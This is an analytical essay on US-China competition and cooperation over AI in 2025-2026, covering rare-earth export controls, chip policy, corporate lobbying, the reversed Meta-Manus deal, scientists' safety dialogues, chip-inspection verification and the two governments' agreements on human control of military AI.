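The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Beijing summit produced a Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods" and a second board where the governments can raise complaints about investment. China's commerce ministry said the two sides would cut tariffs on an equal scale. *On tariffs, China and US ask industry a US$30 billion question* (Wu, 2026) reports that in July both governments asked industry which products to include in tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods each way.

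On 13 November Bessent described an agreement to identify $30 billion in goods for tariff cuts, according to EconoTimes' *US and China seek better tariff terms for $30 billion in goods* (2026). The headline that the state newspaper China Daily ran after the Washington summit, *China, US agree to cut tariffs on $30b of goods* (2026), was premature. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that China's proposed cuts cover farm products, medical equipment and raw materials.

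The full $60 billion is roughly a tenth of the two countries' goods trade in 2024. If the cuts go ahead, soybean farmers and makers of medical scanners will have more reason to defend the truce. But "non-sensitive" presumably excludes advanced chips, so the boards will do little for AI developers, and either government can still tighten its chip rules while protecting its soybean trade.

### Did the rare earths start moving again?

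Evenett compared Chinese exports from November 2025 to April 2026 with the same six months in each of the previous four years. In the table, 100 is the four-year average by weight.

| Product | World | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished magnets | 125 | 150 | 91 |
| Mixed and alloyed metals | 99 | 72 | 40 |
| Neodymium metal | 131 | 86 | 0 |
| Dysprosium metal | 483 | 113 | 0 |

China exported more magnets overall than in any of the four earlier periods, but fewer to the United States than in any of them. Evenett suggests that China may be punishing the United States for starting the trade war and rewarding other countries for restraint.

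The two zeros are weaker evidence than they look. American companies had also bought no neodymium or dysprosium metal from China in some earlier periods, because the United States makes few magnets and mostly imports finished ones. The drop in yttrium shipments is stronger evidence. CSIS reports that China shipped 333 tons to the United States in the eight months before the April controls and 17 tons in the eight months after. Engine makers use yttrium to protect jet engines from heat, and they have been rationing it.

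Evenett's data also omit oxides and other compounds. This may explain why he finds plentiful supplies worldwide, while Reuters' *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026) reported in May that China's exports of heavy rare earths were still down by half. China may have supplied the rest of the world less freely than the table suggests.

Several other measures also show the shortfall in the United States. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University found that magnet shipments to the country fell by 22% in the year to April 2026. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) put them 20% below the 2022–2024 average in July. In November a CSIS analysis found total American rare-earth imports nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026). There are similar signs for gallium, a metal used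 in some chips. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* reports that its price outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, while the price inside China held steady.

China seems to have kept its formal promise to suspend the October rules while using the April licences to limit what the United States received. Some American buyers may have wanted less or found other sellers, but weak demand would not explain rationing and record prices.

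The licences may also give China something like the panopticon effect, because a ministry that approves a volume for each customer learns which foreign companies need which metals, and how badly.

### Restraint, or time to prepare

One reading of the truce is that each government saw how much the other could hurt it and stepped back. The sequence of events in October 2025 supports this reading, as does China's decision in November 2026 to extend the pause on its second group of mineral controls only eight days after the Americans issued their rule on overseas data centres. CSIS writes that the need for rare earths has repeatedly restrained the United States from using its own economic weapons.

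This restraint applied to the most drastic measures but not to many others. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China put ten American companies on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), American officials are considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models. The data-centre rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

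The other reading is that the truce bought time. Caixin took this view the day after the Busan meeting in *China-U.S. Rare Earth Truce Buys Time as Washington Hunts New Supply Chains* (2025), and The Wire China (2025) soon described each country as rushing to reduce the other's leverage over it.

American spending fits this well. The Trump administration has committed more than $7.3 billion to rare-earth supplies, by CSIS's count. The Pentagon put $400 million into MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and became its largest shareholder. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 per kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium for ten years and promised to buy every magnet from a planned factory. Another $2 billion went to the national defence stockpile. The government has also backed mines and refineries in Australia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

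In Keohane and Nye's terms, the stockpile makes the United States less sensitive to a cut-off, while the refineries make it less vulnerable because they still help after the stockpile runs out.

China's limits on H200 imports and its support for Huawei serve the same purpose. Farrell and Newman wrote in 2019 that the American ban on supplying the telecoms company ZTE had already led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

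Spending alone doesn't show which reading is right, because a government that feels restrained by dependence also has reason to reduce it. The timing doesn't settle the question either. The MP Materials deal dates from July 2025, three months before Busan, so the April shock started the American effort and the truce at most allowed it to continue.

The length of the commitments is better evidence. A government that expected mutual dependence to keep the peace would not need a ten-year price guarantee to escape it, and the truce now runs for two months at a time. CSIS treats American restraint as a weakness to fix, arguing that ending the dependence would leave the United States freer to use tariffs, sanctions and export controls.

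An example with invented numbers shows how the two readings fit together. Suppose a government would gain 8 by cutting its rival off from an important product, but would lose 3 in exports and another 10 from the rival's retaliation. The total loss would be 13, so it holds back. If it then builds substitutes that reduce the loss from retaliation to 4, the total loss falls to 7 and the cut-off becomes worthwhile, even though the rival has done nothing new.

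So vulnerability probably restrained both governments in 2025, and both are now working to become less vulnerable. The one that succeeds first will be freer to act, which gives each a reason to hurry. The data-centre rule may be an early sign that the restraint is weakening, since the United States went ahead with it while still short of rare earths. But the scandal over Huang's resignation had also made the rule more popular in Washington, so we cannot tell whether American officials feared Chinese retaliation less or wanted the rule more.

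### Why using a chokepoint weakens it

A buyer will usually accept a single supplier that is cheap and seems reliable. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country $40 billion, while maintaining an alternative source would cost $2 billion a year. If its officials put the chance of a cut-off at 2% a year, the expected annual loss is only $0.8 billion, and the alternative looks like a waste of money. After one cut-off, they may raise their estimate to 10%, which brings the expected loss to $4 billion, and they build the alternative. If it can replace half of the lost supply, the next cut-off would cost perhaps $20 billion, so threatening one would give the supplier about half as much leverage.

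An unused threat can have the same effect, since it also changes what the buyer expects, as in Copeland's theory of trade expectations.

It seems too early to conclude, as CSIS does, that China's controls have "backfired". The controls won a real concession at Busan, and most of the American projects have yet to produce anything. Japan's experience shows how long it can take to replace Chinese supply. China cut off Japan's rare earths during a territorial dispute in 2010, and Japan then invested $250 million in the Australian company Lynas. In May 2025 Lynas became the first company outside China to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide. Japan still gets 60% of its rare-earth imports from China, according to Quartz's *There's a fragile trade war truce*.

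One reason is that private investors know a dominant supplier can let prices fall until a new competitor goes bankrupt. The American price guarantee is meant to remove that danger. If the market price fell to $70 per kilogram, the government would pay the producer the $40 needed to reach the guaranteed $110, or $40 million for every 1,000 tonnes. Taxpayers would bear that cost for as long as Chinese producers kept prices low.

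The supplier can also slow the search for substitutes. China's October measures would have restricted the technology that other countries need to build their own refineries and magnet factories. Supplying most customers reliably also helps, because European and Japanese companies that can get Chinese magnets have less reason to pay more for others. Evenett argues instead that every buyer now has a stronger incentive to find another supplier. He is probably right about governments, but a company that pays more elsewhere has to compete with companies that still buy from China.

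A government whose chokepoint is slowly weakening is also tempted to use it while it still works. If Chinese officials expect American refineries to be running by 2030, a threat gives them more leverage in 2027 than it will later. American officials face the same calculation over chips as Huawei improves.

From 1 January 2027, nine days before the truce expires, Pentagon rules will bar American weapons makers from using Chinese rare-earth magnets. The ban will be an early test of how far the United States has reduced its dependence on China. CSIS doubted in spring 2026 that weapons makers could comply without far more production outside China. If the Pentagon has to grant exceptions, Chinese officials will know before the truce ends how much American arms production still depends on China.

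## Can companies and researchers act on a shared interest?

The Chinese government could use rare earths to change American policy, but companies and researchers usually have to persuade their own government. A company has influence if its government acts differently because of what the company wants. This influence is hard to see when the company and the government agree, so cases where they disagreed are better evidence.

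### What American companies ask for

American AI companies lobby for opposing policies on China. Transformer reports that Nvidia has called export controls "misguided", and an industry council that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed tighter controls. Anthropic wants them tightened. Other companies bring up China mainly to argue for domestic policies they want.

| Company | What it wants from government | How China comes into the argument |
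|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell chips abroad | America wins if the world builds on its technology |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | An authoritarian state must not get powerful AI first |
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | Otherwise Chinese AI will overtake American AI |
| Meta, through a group it funds | No patchwork of state AI laws | State laws would let China surge ahead |
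| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI | China is spending more, or will control AI |

Only Nvidia's request depends on a tie with China. OpenAI justifies its request by presenting China as a rival. Its submission on Trump's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times and cites it in support of every proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data.

Meta's history suggests that a company's position on China depends on its prospects there, since a company that has given up on the Chinese market has no ties to protect. In 2016, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. In 2018, he warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

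The argument that regulation helps China has had mixed success. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation made the same case in Congress. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the House passed the ban, but it did not become law.

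Money has not guaranteed success either. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a campaign group that raised more than $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that would help China lead in AI. After the November 2026 midterm elections, another Transformer article, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favouring AI safety had done well.

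### Did companies invent the race?

Some companies talked about a race before most officials did. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded it was just a sales pitch. Defence contractors gave similar warnings and did well. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and in that period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

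Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke go further in The Wire China, arguing that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify the race and resist regulation. Abiri partly blames politicians because they like simple stories. He calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". It rests on the belief that an extra month of speed always does more for national security than oversight could. He objects that the speed gains little, since by one measure the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

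These sources are less independent than they seem, because Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on the research behind Transformer's article, and Abiri cites him. They document well that companies promoted the story and gained from it, but whether officials would have believed it anyway is a separate question.

Officials did have their own reasons. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence circles noticed at once. The Biden administration issued its first broad chip controls in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. Transformer traces them partly to officials who had come from research institutes and worried about national security and advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, had funded some of those institutes. It has close links to Anthropic and also funds Transformer. This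 outside influence did not come mainly from companies looking for sales.

The controls also took business away from Nvidia, which opposed them, so the chip industry was probably not in charge of the policy.

Under Trump, officials still spoke of a race but changed what they meant by it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant a world running on American technology, which is close to Nvidia's own argument for selling chips. Officials thus used the idea of a race to justify withholding chips under one president and selling them under the next. Companies have had considerable success in influencing how the government responds to its fear of China, though they probably did not create that fear.

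### Who may leave China

The Chinese government can control AI companies more directly, by restricting the people who run them. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the officials feared that the travellers would reveal secrets, or that the American government would detain them as bargaining chips. Canada had held a Huawei executive at American request during Trump's first term. GZERO Media (2025) reports that the warning came from local officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai, and that there was no official ban.

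By early 2026 the warnings had become requirements, and some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval to go abroad. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), summarising the report, notes that many details are unclear, including whether the rule covers the families of everyone whose travel is restricted.

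A regulation that took effect on 15 September formalises part of this. According to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), the authorities can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person breaks the rules on exports or technology transfer in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) stresses that someone's job or employer is not enough reason to stop them, and that officials must give written notice of the facts.

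The reported travel permits go well beyond that. An executive's child has not broken an export rule, so officials must be relying on some other power or on informal pressure. Informal pressure is harder to challenge because there may be no written decision to appeal.

The Chinese government has real know-how to protect, and American officials also worry about losing theirs. But the permits apply to the founders and senior researchers whose foreign contacts optimists value most. The permits may also backfire. Bloomberg's report, as InternetUA (2026) summarises it, suggests that ambitious people may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. Some would leave before they became important enough to need permission.

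### How China undid the sale of Manus

Bloomberg's sources said officials had grown more worried about losing talent after Meta bought Manus, a Singapore-based AI agent startup with Chinese founders. Meta completed the purchase in late December 2025 for about $2 billion. On 8 January China's commerce ministry announced it would look into the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

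In March the Chinese authorities barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about such reports, said they did not know of any ban. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it. The Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) describes the announcement as a single line.

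Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, pointed out that it was not obvious how Meta could return a company it had owned for four months. In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase out its products, while Manus's founders sought $1 billion towards a buyback, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026).

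Manus became independent again on 1 September, with its founders back in charge. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that Tencent and other earlier shareholders had bought it back from Meta for $2 billion. On 8 October its parent company announced it had raised more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026; the headline sum is in Singapore dollars) also reports that Manus will not start the process of listing in Hong Kong before 2027.

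The deal failed even though the founders and investors wanted to sell, Meta wanted to buy, and Singapore's government said that the affair had broken no local law. Chinese officials had limited power over a Singapore company with an American owner, but two of its founders were in China and could not leave, which probably mattered more than where the company was based.

The investors may have gained. Meta paid about $2 billion for Manus, or about 20 times its annual revenue of about $100 million. By June 2026, revenue had reportedly reached an annual rate of about $500 million, so the investors bought the company back for about four times its revenue when they paid $2 billion. If it was worth ten times its revenue, its value was about $5 billion.

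Manus was also losing access to Meta's systems and had to delete some user data, so the true gain may have been much smaller. But people who had profited from the sale to an American company also stood to profit when the government cancelled it, so they had little reason to oppose the cancellation.

The next such sale will be harder to attempt. The Jerusalem Post reports that under rules China issued later in 2026, the State Council can review overseas investments and asset transfers on security grounds and order investors to sell their shares. The rules do not specify which kinds of deal are forbidden, so a founder cannot know in advance whether the government will object to a foreign sale.

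### The American government overrules companies too

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release, and had stated that it created no licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now licenses AI models in practice.

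Anthropic had spent years asking for export controls on chips, but agreeing with the government about China did not protect it from the same kind of power.

The American government has also reversed a completed purchase. In 2019 it pressed the Chinese company Kunlun to sell the dating app Grindr, which Kunlun had owned outright since the previous year. Grindr was an American company, whereas with Manus the Chinese government claimed a say over a company based in a third country, much as the American government does with foreign goods made using American technology.

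Neither government explained itself well in 2026. The Chinese planning agency published one line about Manus, and by early November the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing models, according to The Information.

The two systems differ more in what a company can do afterwards. Anthropic can sue the government, criticise it in public and support candidates who would limit its powers. Nvidia lobbied openly against a security policy and got part of it reversed. American AI executives do not need a permit to take their families abroad. However, the China Initiative showed that researchers of Chinese heritage had reason to fear their own government. A Chinese founder who opposed a security decision would have far fewer ways to resist it and would risk more by trying.

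### Influence from inside the Chinese system

The Manus case could give too bleak a picture of Chinese policymaking, because policy disagreements in China tend to happen in private. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, which is consistent with official plans. In February 2025, with government support, leading Chinese scientists and policy experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Founders also have access to the leadership, and Liang was among the entrepreneurs who met Xi in Beijing that month.

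Access is weak evidence of influence, though. If advisers and leaders both want AI mainly for economic growth, we cannot tell who persuaded whom. The same problem makes it hard to tell whether American companies taught officials to fear China. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also cite an April 2025 law that promised private businesses stronger rights, but it did not prevent the Manus deal from failing a year later.

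The limits on H200 imports are a better test, because Chinese internet companies wanted far more of the chips than their government would let in. The companies may have persuaded officials to eventually allow some, or officials may have decided on their own that China's best developers needed them. Either way, the government kept its policy but applied it less strictly. Chinese experts and founders seem able to influence such details, and may well influence a policy before the leadership commits to it. There is much less evidence that they can reverse a security decision.

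What Americans say can also weaken people in China who argue for AI safety. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the American AI plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. American companies that promote the race to avoid regulation at home may therefore be undermining the people in China most likely to share their engineers' worries about safety.

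### Could the laboratories slow down together?

By September 2026 the leaders of several American AI companies had publicly supported slowing AI development. If each company would slow down only if its competitors did too, the companies would have to discuss it with each other. Competition law makes such discussions risky, because customers may get less for their money when competitors agree to hold back a product.

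On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

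The suit may fail, because saying in public that everyone should slow down is very different from agreeing to do it. It can still make companies more careful about what they discuss. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance would help companies that want to compare test results more than companies that want to agree on a pause.

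No leading Chinese laboratory is known to have offered to join a slowdown, which is unsurprising given their incentives. DeepSeek, for example, is short of computing power. It could catch up if the leading American companies paused while it carried on, but it would stay behind if it paused too. A Chinese laboratory would have a reason to join only if it thought the next generation of models was dangerous to everyone, including itself, or if the Americans offered something in return, such as chips.

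American companies cannot offer advanced chips without their government's permission, and some of the Chinese researchers they would need to talk to cannot travel without the Chinese government's permission. An antitrust waiver would remove an obstacle to an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI, but any agreement that included DeepSeek would still need approval from both governments.

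## Has shared danger produced more cooperation than shared profit?

The American and Chinese governments have reached several agreements about AI since 2024, mostly about its dangers. They agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and to warn each other about AI accidents. Meanwhile, they have blocked each other's chips, investments and software. Shared danger may therefore have led to cooperation that shared profit could not. The Cold War offers some support for this, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons even though they hardly traded with each other.

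### How scientists helped to limit missile defences

In July 1957, 22 scientists met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. They came from both sides of the Cold War and included the physicist Zhou Peiyuan of Peking University. The Pugwash conferences became a regular meeting place for American and Soviet scientists, who attended as private individuals but often advised their governments. Diplomats now call such unofficial talks between experts Track II dialogues.

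At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both be safer without missile defences. Such defences can reward whoever strikes first. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 100. Against a full attack, the defence is nearly useless, since 900 missiles get through. But if a country strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles, its defence can stop the 100 that remain. The rival can restore the balance by building more missiles, but then both countries have spent a great deal and neither is safer.

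Soviet leaders took years to accept this. In June 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin angrily rejected the argument when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to him. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each.

Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces the idea of nuclear arms control from a small group of American strategists to the American government and then to the Soviet Union, partly through meetings like Pugwash. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) finds that the influence of scientists on both sides depended on their country's political system. Few people could reach a Soviet leader, but a leader they persuaded could change policy quickly, whereas American scientists could get a hearing more easily but had to compete with opponents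 who could get one too.

The extent of the scientists' influence is doubtful. Missile defences were expensive and worked badly, and new missiles with several warheads made them easier to overwhelm. The US Senate approved the American system in 1969 by a single vote. Both governments therefore had reasons unrelated to Pugwash to want a limit on defences. The scientists most plausibly contributed a shared explanation of the problem, without which Soviet officials might have thought an American offer to limit defences was a trick.

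Trade does not explain the treaty either. Large American grain sales to the Soviet Union came later in 1972, although President Richard Nixon had used the prospect of trade to encourage Soviet restraint. The treaty was also easier to verify than an AI agreement would be, because each country could count the other's missile sites by satellite, while satellite images cannot show what a data centre is training.

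### The experts who meet now

The longest-running channel on AI and security links the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with a centre at Tsinghua University. It has held 14 rounds of talks since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The two institutions have also published three reports on terminology. Shared definitions matter because the two countries could otherwise sign the same agreement and build very different weapons. For example, an American officer might take "human control" to mean that a person approves each strike, while a Chinese officer takes it to mean that a person can switch the system off.

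Xiao Qian, who asked for a common vocabulary and joint exercises, is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) lists loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and biological weapons among the subjects that such talks have covered. Xiao reports that many experts on both sides have similar worries about where AI is heading. But people who choose to attend safety talks are likely to worry about safety, so their agreement is weak evidence of what officials who stay away think.

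The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The first meeting was in Britain in October 2023. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, citing Cold War cooperation between scientists as a precedent. One red line was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

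Two years later Alibaba announced that one of its models had spent a month improving its own training. Alibaba had presumably approved the project, but the scientists had wanted human participation as well as approval, and the company described the runs as fully automated. It faced no penalty because the red lines are not binding.

A conference in Singapore in May 2026 involved the companies more deeply. It produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which lists priorities for safety research. The more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The 2025 version covered how to assess risks, build safer systems and control them in use. The 2026 version adds how society can withstand the failures that still occur, because attacks and accidents had become more common.

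The final document came out in July, the month after Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts to copy Anthropic's model. Employees of both companies are still among the document's contributors. This is slight evidence that researchers can cooperate on the dangers of AI while their employers fight over profit. But this cooperation required very little of the companies, because the document sets a research agenda and commits nobody to a policy.

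### Which safety research can rivals share?

Some kinds of safety research are riskier to share than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, examines which areas are suitable for joint work. They worry about work that advances dangerous capabilities, exposes sensitive information or gives one side a chance to harm the other, for example by planting a flaw in shared software.

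Much safety research carries the first of these risks because it also makes models better. A method that gets a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer, but also easier to sell and more useful to an army. Tests for dangerous abilities have a different problem, which is that a rival could learn from the questions and answers in them. To check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, researchers need difficult questions about biological weapons and a record of what a good answer looks like.

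Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be the most suitable areas for cooperation. Verification means checking that someone is keeping a promise. Sharing research on it gives away less than sharing research on capabilities, because a better way to inspect a data centre does not make the models there more capable. Both sides also have to understand a method before either will trust the result, so a secret method would not work. Grieco's relative-gains formula also implies that a government has little reason to refuse a method that benefits both countries about equally, even if it cares a great deal about its rival's gains.

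Yonadav Shavit describes how such a check could work in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an early language model:

1. While a chip trains a model, it occasionally records a fingerprint of the model's parameters. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the parameters but changes if they change.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
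3. An inspector picks some chips at random, and the developer has to produce records that match their fingerprints.
4. The inspector repeats short stretches of the training, on a computer both sides trust, to make sure the records are genuine.

The inspector needs to examine only a small number of chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5,000 for a forbidden project. Each chip picked at random has a 95% chance of not being used for the project, so the chance of picking 60 chips and finding none that are is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. A sample of 60 would therefore catch the company about 95% of the time.

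The harder problem is chips the inspector does not know about. Chinese developers have rented billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips in other countries, and hundreds of thousands of licensed ones were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. An inspector with an incomplete list could check every chip on it and still miss the forbidden project. Using an inspection method also reveals more than developing it. American and Chinese engineers could develop Shavit's method together without learning anything about each other's models, but an inspector who used it in Hangzhou would learn how many chips Alibaba had there.

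An inspection method that works only while the other side does not understand it would be a poor basis for a treaty. A government that helps design an inspection may also learn how to cheat it, but cryptographers face the same problem and assume that attackers know how their codes work.

### What the governments have agreed

The official record is longer than the public argument about an AI race would suggest, but most entries are short.

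| Date | What the two governments agreed or did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva | No second round under Biden |
| November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | No published means of checking |
| October 2025 | Said they would pursue cooperation on AI, after the Busan summit | No agreement on AI until May 2026 |
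| May 2026 | To open an official dialogue on AI | Talks on AI in September |
| September 2026 | To hold a further exchange in or by November and set up a channel for AI incidents | No published rules for the channel |
| November 2026 | Humans should be involved in major military actions, according to Bessent | No published joint text |

The nuclear statement, which Biden and Xi made in Lima, is the clearest of these. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still be used elsewhere, for instance to sort radar signals or track submarines. Sun Chenghao, who wrote part of the Tsinghua report, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Sun suggests that experts examine those systems step by step to work out where AI would be too dangerous. Other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, could adopt the Lima principle.

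The statement required little of either government, because neither Biden nor Xi would have wanted software to start a nuclear war, and each would probably have kept control of that decision anyway. The promise can still be useful if it reassures the other side, but it doesn't show whether either government would give up something it wants.

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the meeting with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". On 21 September, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that the two countries' negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations. Trump and Xi met in Washington three days later.

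Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The countries agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
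| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The texts match closely, which is a good sign after the conflicting accounts of the trade truce and the Beijing summit. The difference in names mostly reflects Trump's taste, but it could cause confusion in an emergency. Engineers who use "superintelligence" in its usual sense might be more alarmed than they should be by a message about an "SI incident". The experts from Brookings and Tsinghua have spent years trying to prevent such misunderstandings.

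The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese statement gave few details. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' friendship.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

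The American account of the November summit comes mainly from Bessent. In the television interview reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement in more than one way. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

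Under the first of these promises, a drone could not choose a target unless a person took part in the choice, while under the last, a general could launch an operation and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Even "involved" is vague, since an officer who has five seconds to approve a list of 200 targets is involved in a sense.

A promise not to let computers start a war would be much easier to keep than a promise to require human approval for every use of force. Few commanders want a computer to start a war, but many might want one to shoot down an incoming missile before a person could react. An army that waits for human approval may lose a battle to one that does not, so each side has a reason to take people out of fast decisions, whatever its rival does. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a person or a program gave an order.

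The Chinese account does not mention military AI. Xinhua reported on 19 November that Xi had called for the two countries to communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. It also reported that the leaders had agreed to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", the Chinese government's phrase for the relationship. The omission does not contradict Bessent. Chinese officials may think that "human control" covers weapons, or they may have discussed the matter without considering it an agreement. But without a Chinese text on military AI, it is hard to know what China has promised.

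On 20 November, Trump also told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Chinese-language service of Sputnik, the Russian state outlet that published *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting includes nothing so definite. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

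It is also unclear whether the dialogue has met. Both governments called the November session the "next" exchange, which suggests they counted the September discussion as the first. If so, trade negotiators have already held one round. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department without naming it (Wallstreetcn, 2026). Bessent said around 11 November that the countries had launched the dialogue, but neither government seems to have announced a separate November session or who took part. They may have decided that the Shenzhen summit was enough.

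### An emergency line without agreed emergencies

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. Some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to use it. By mid-November, the governments had not said who would staff it or what either should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

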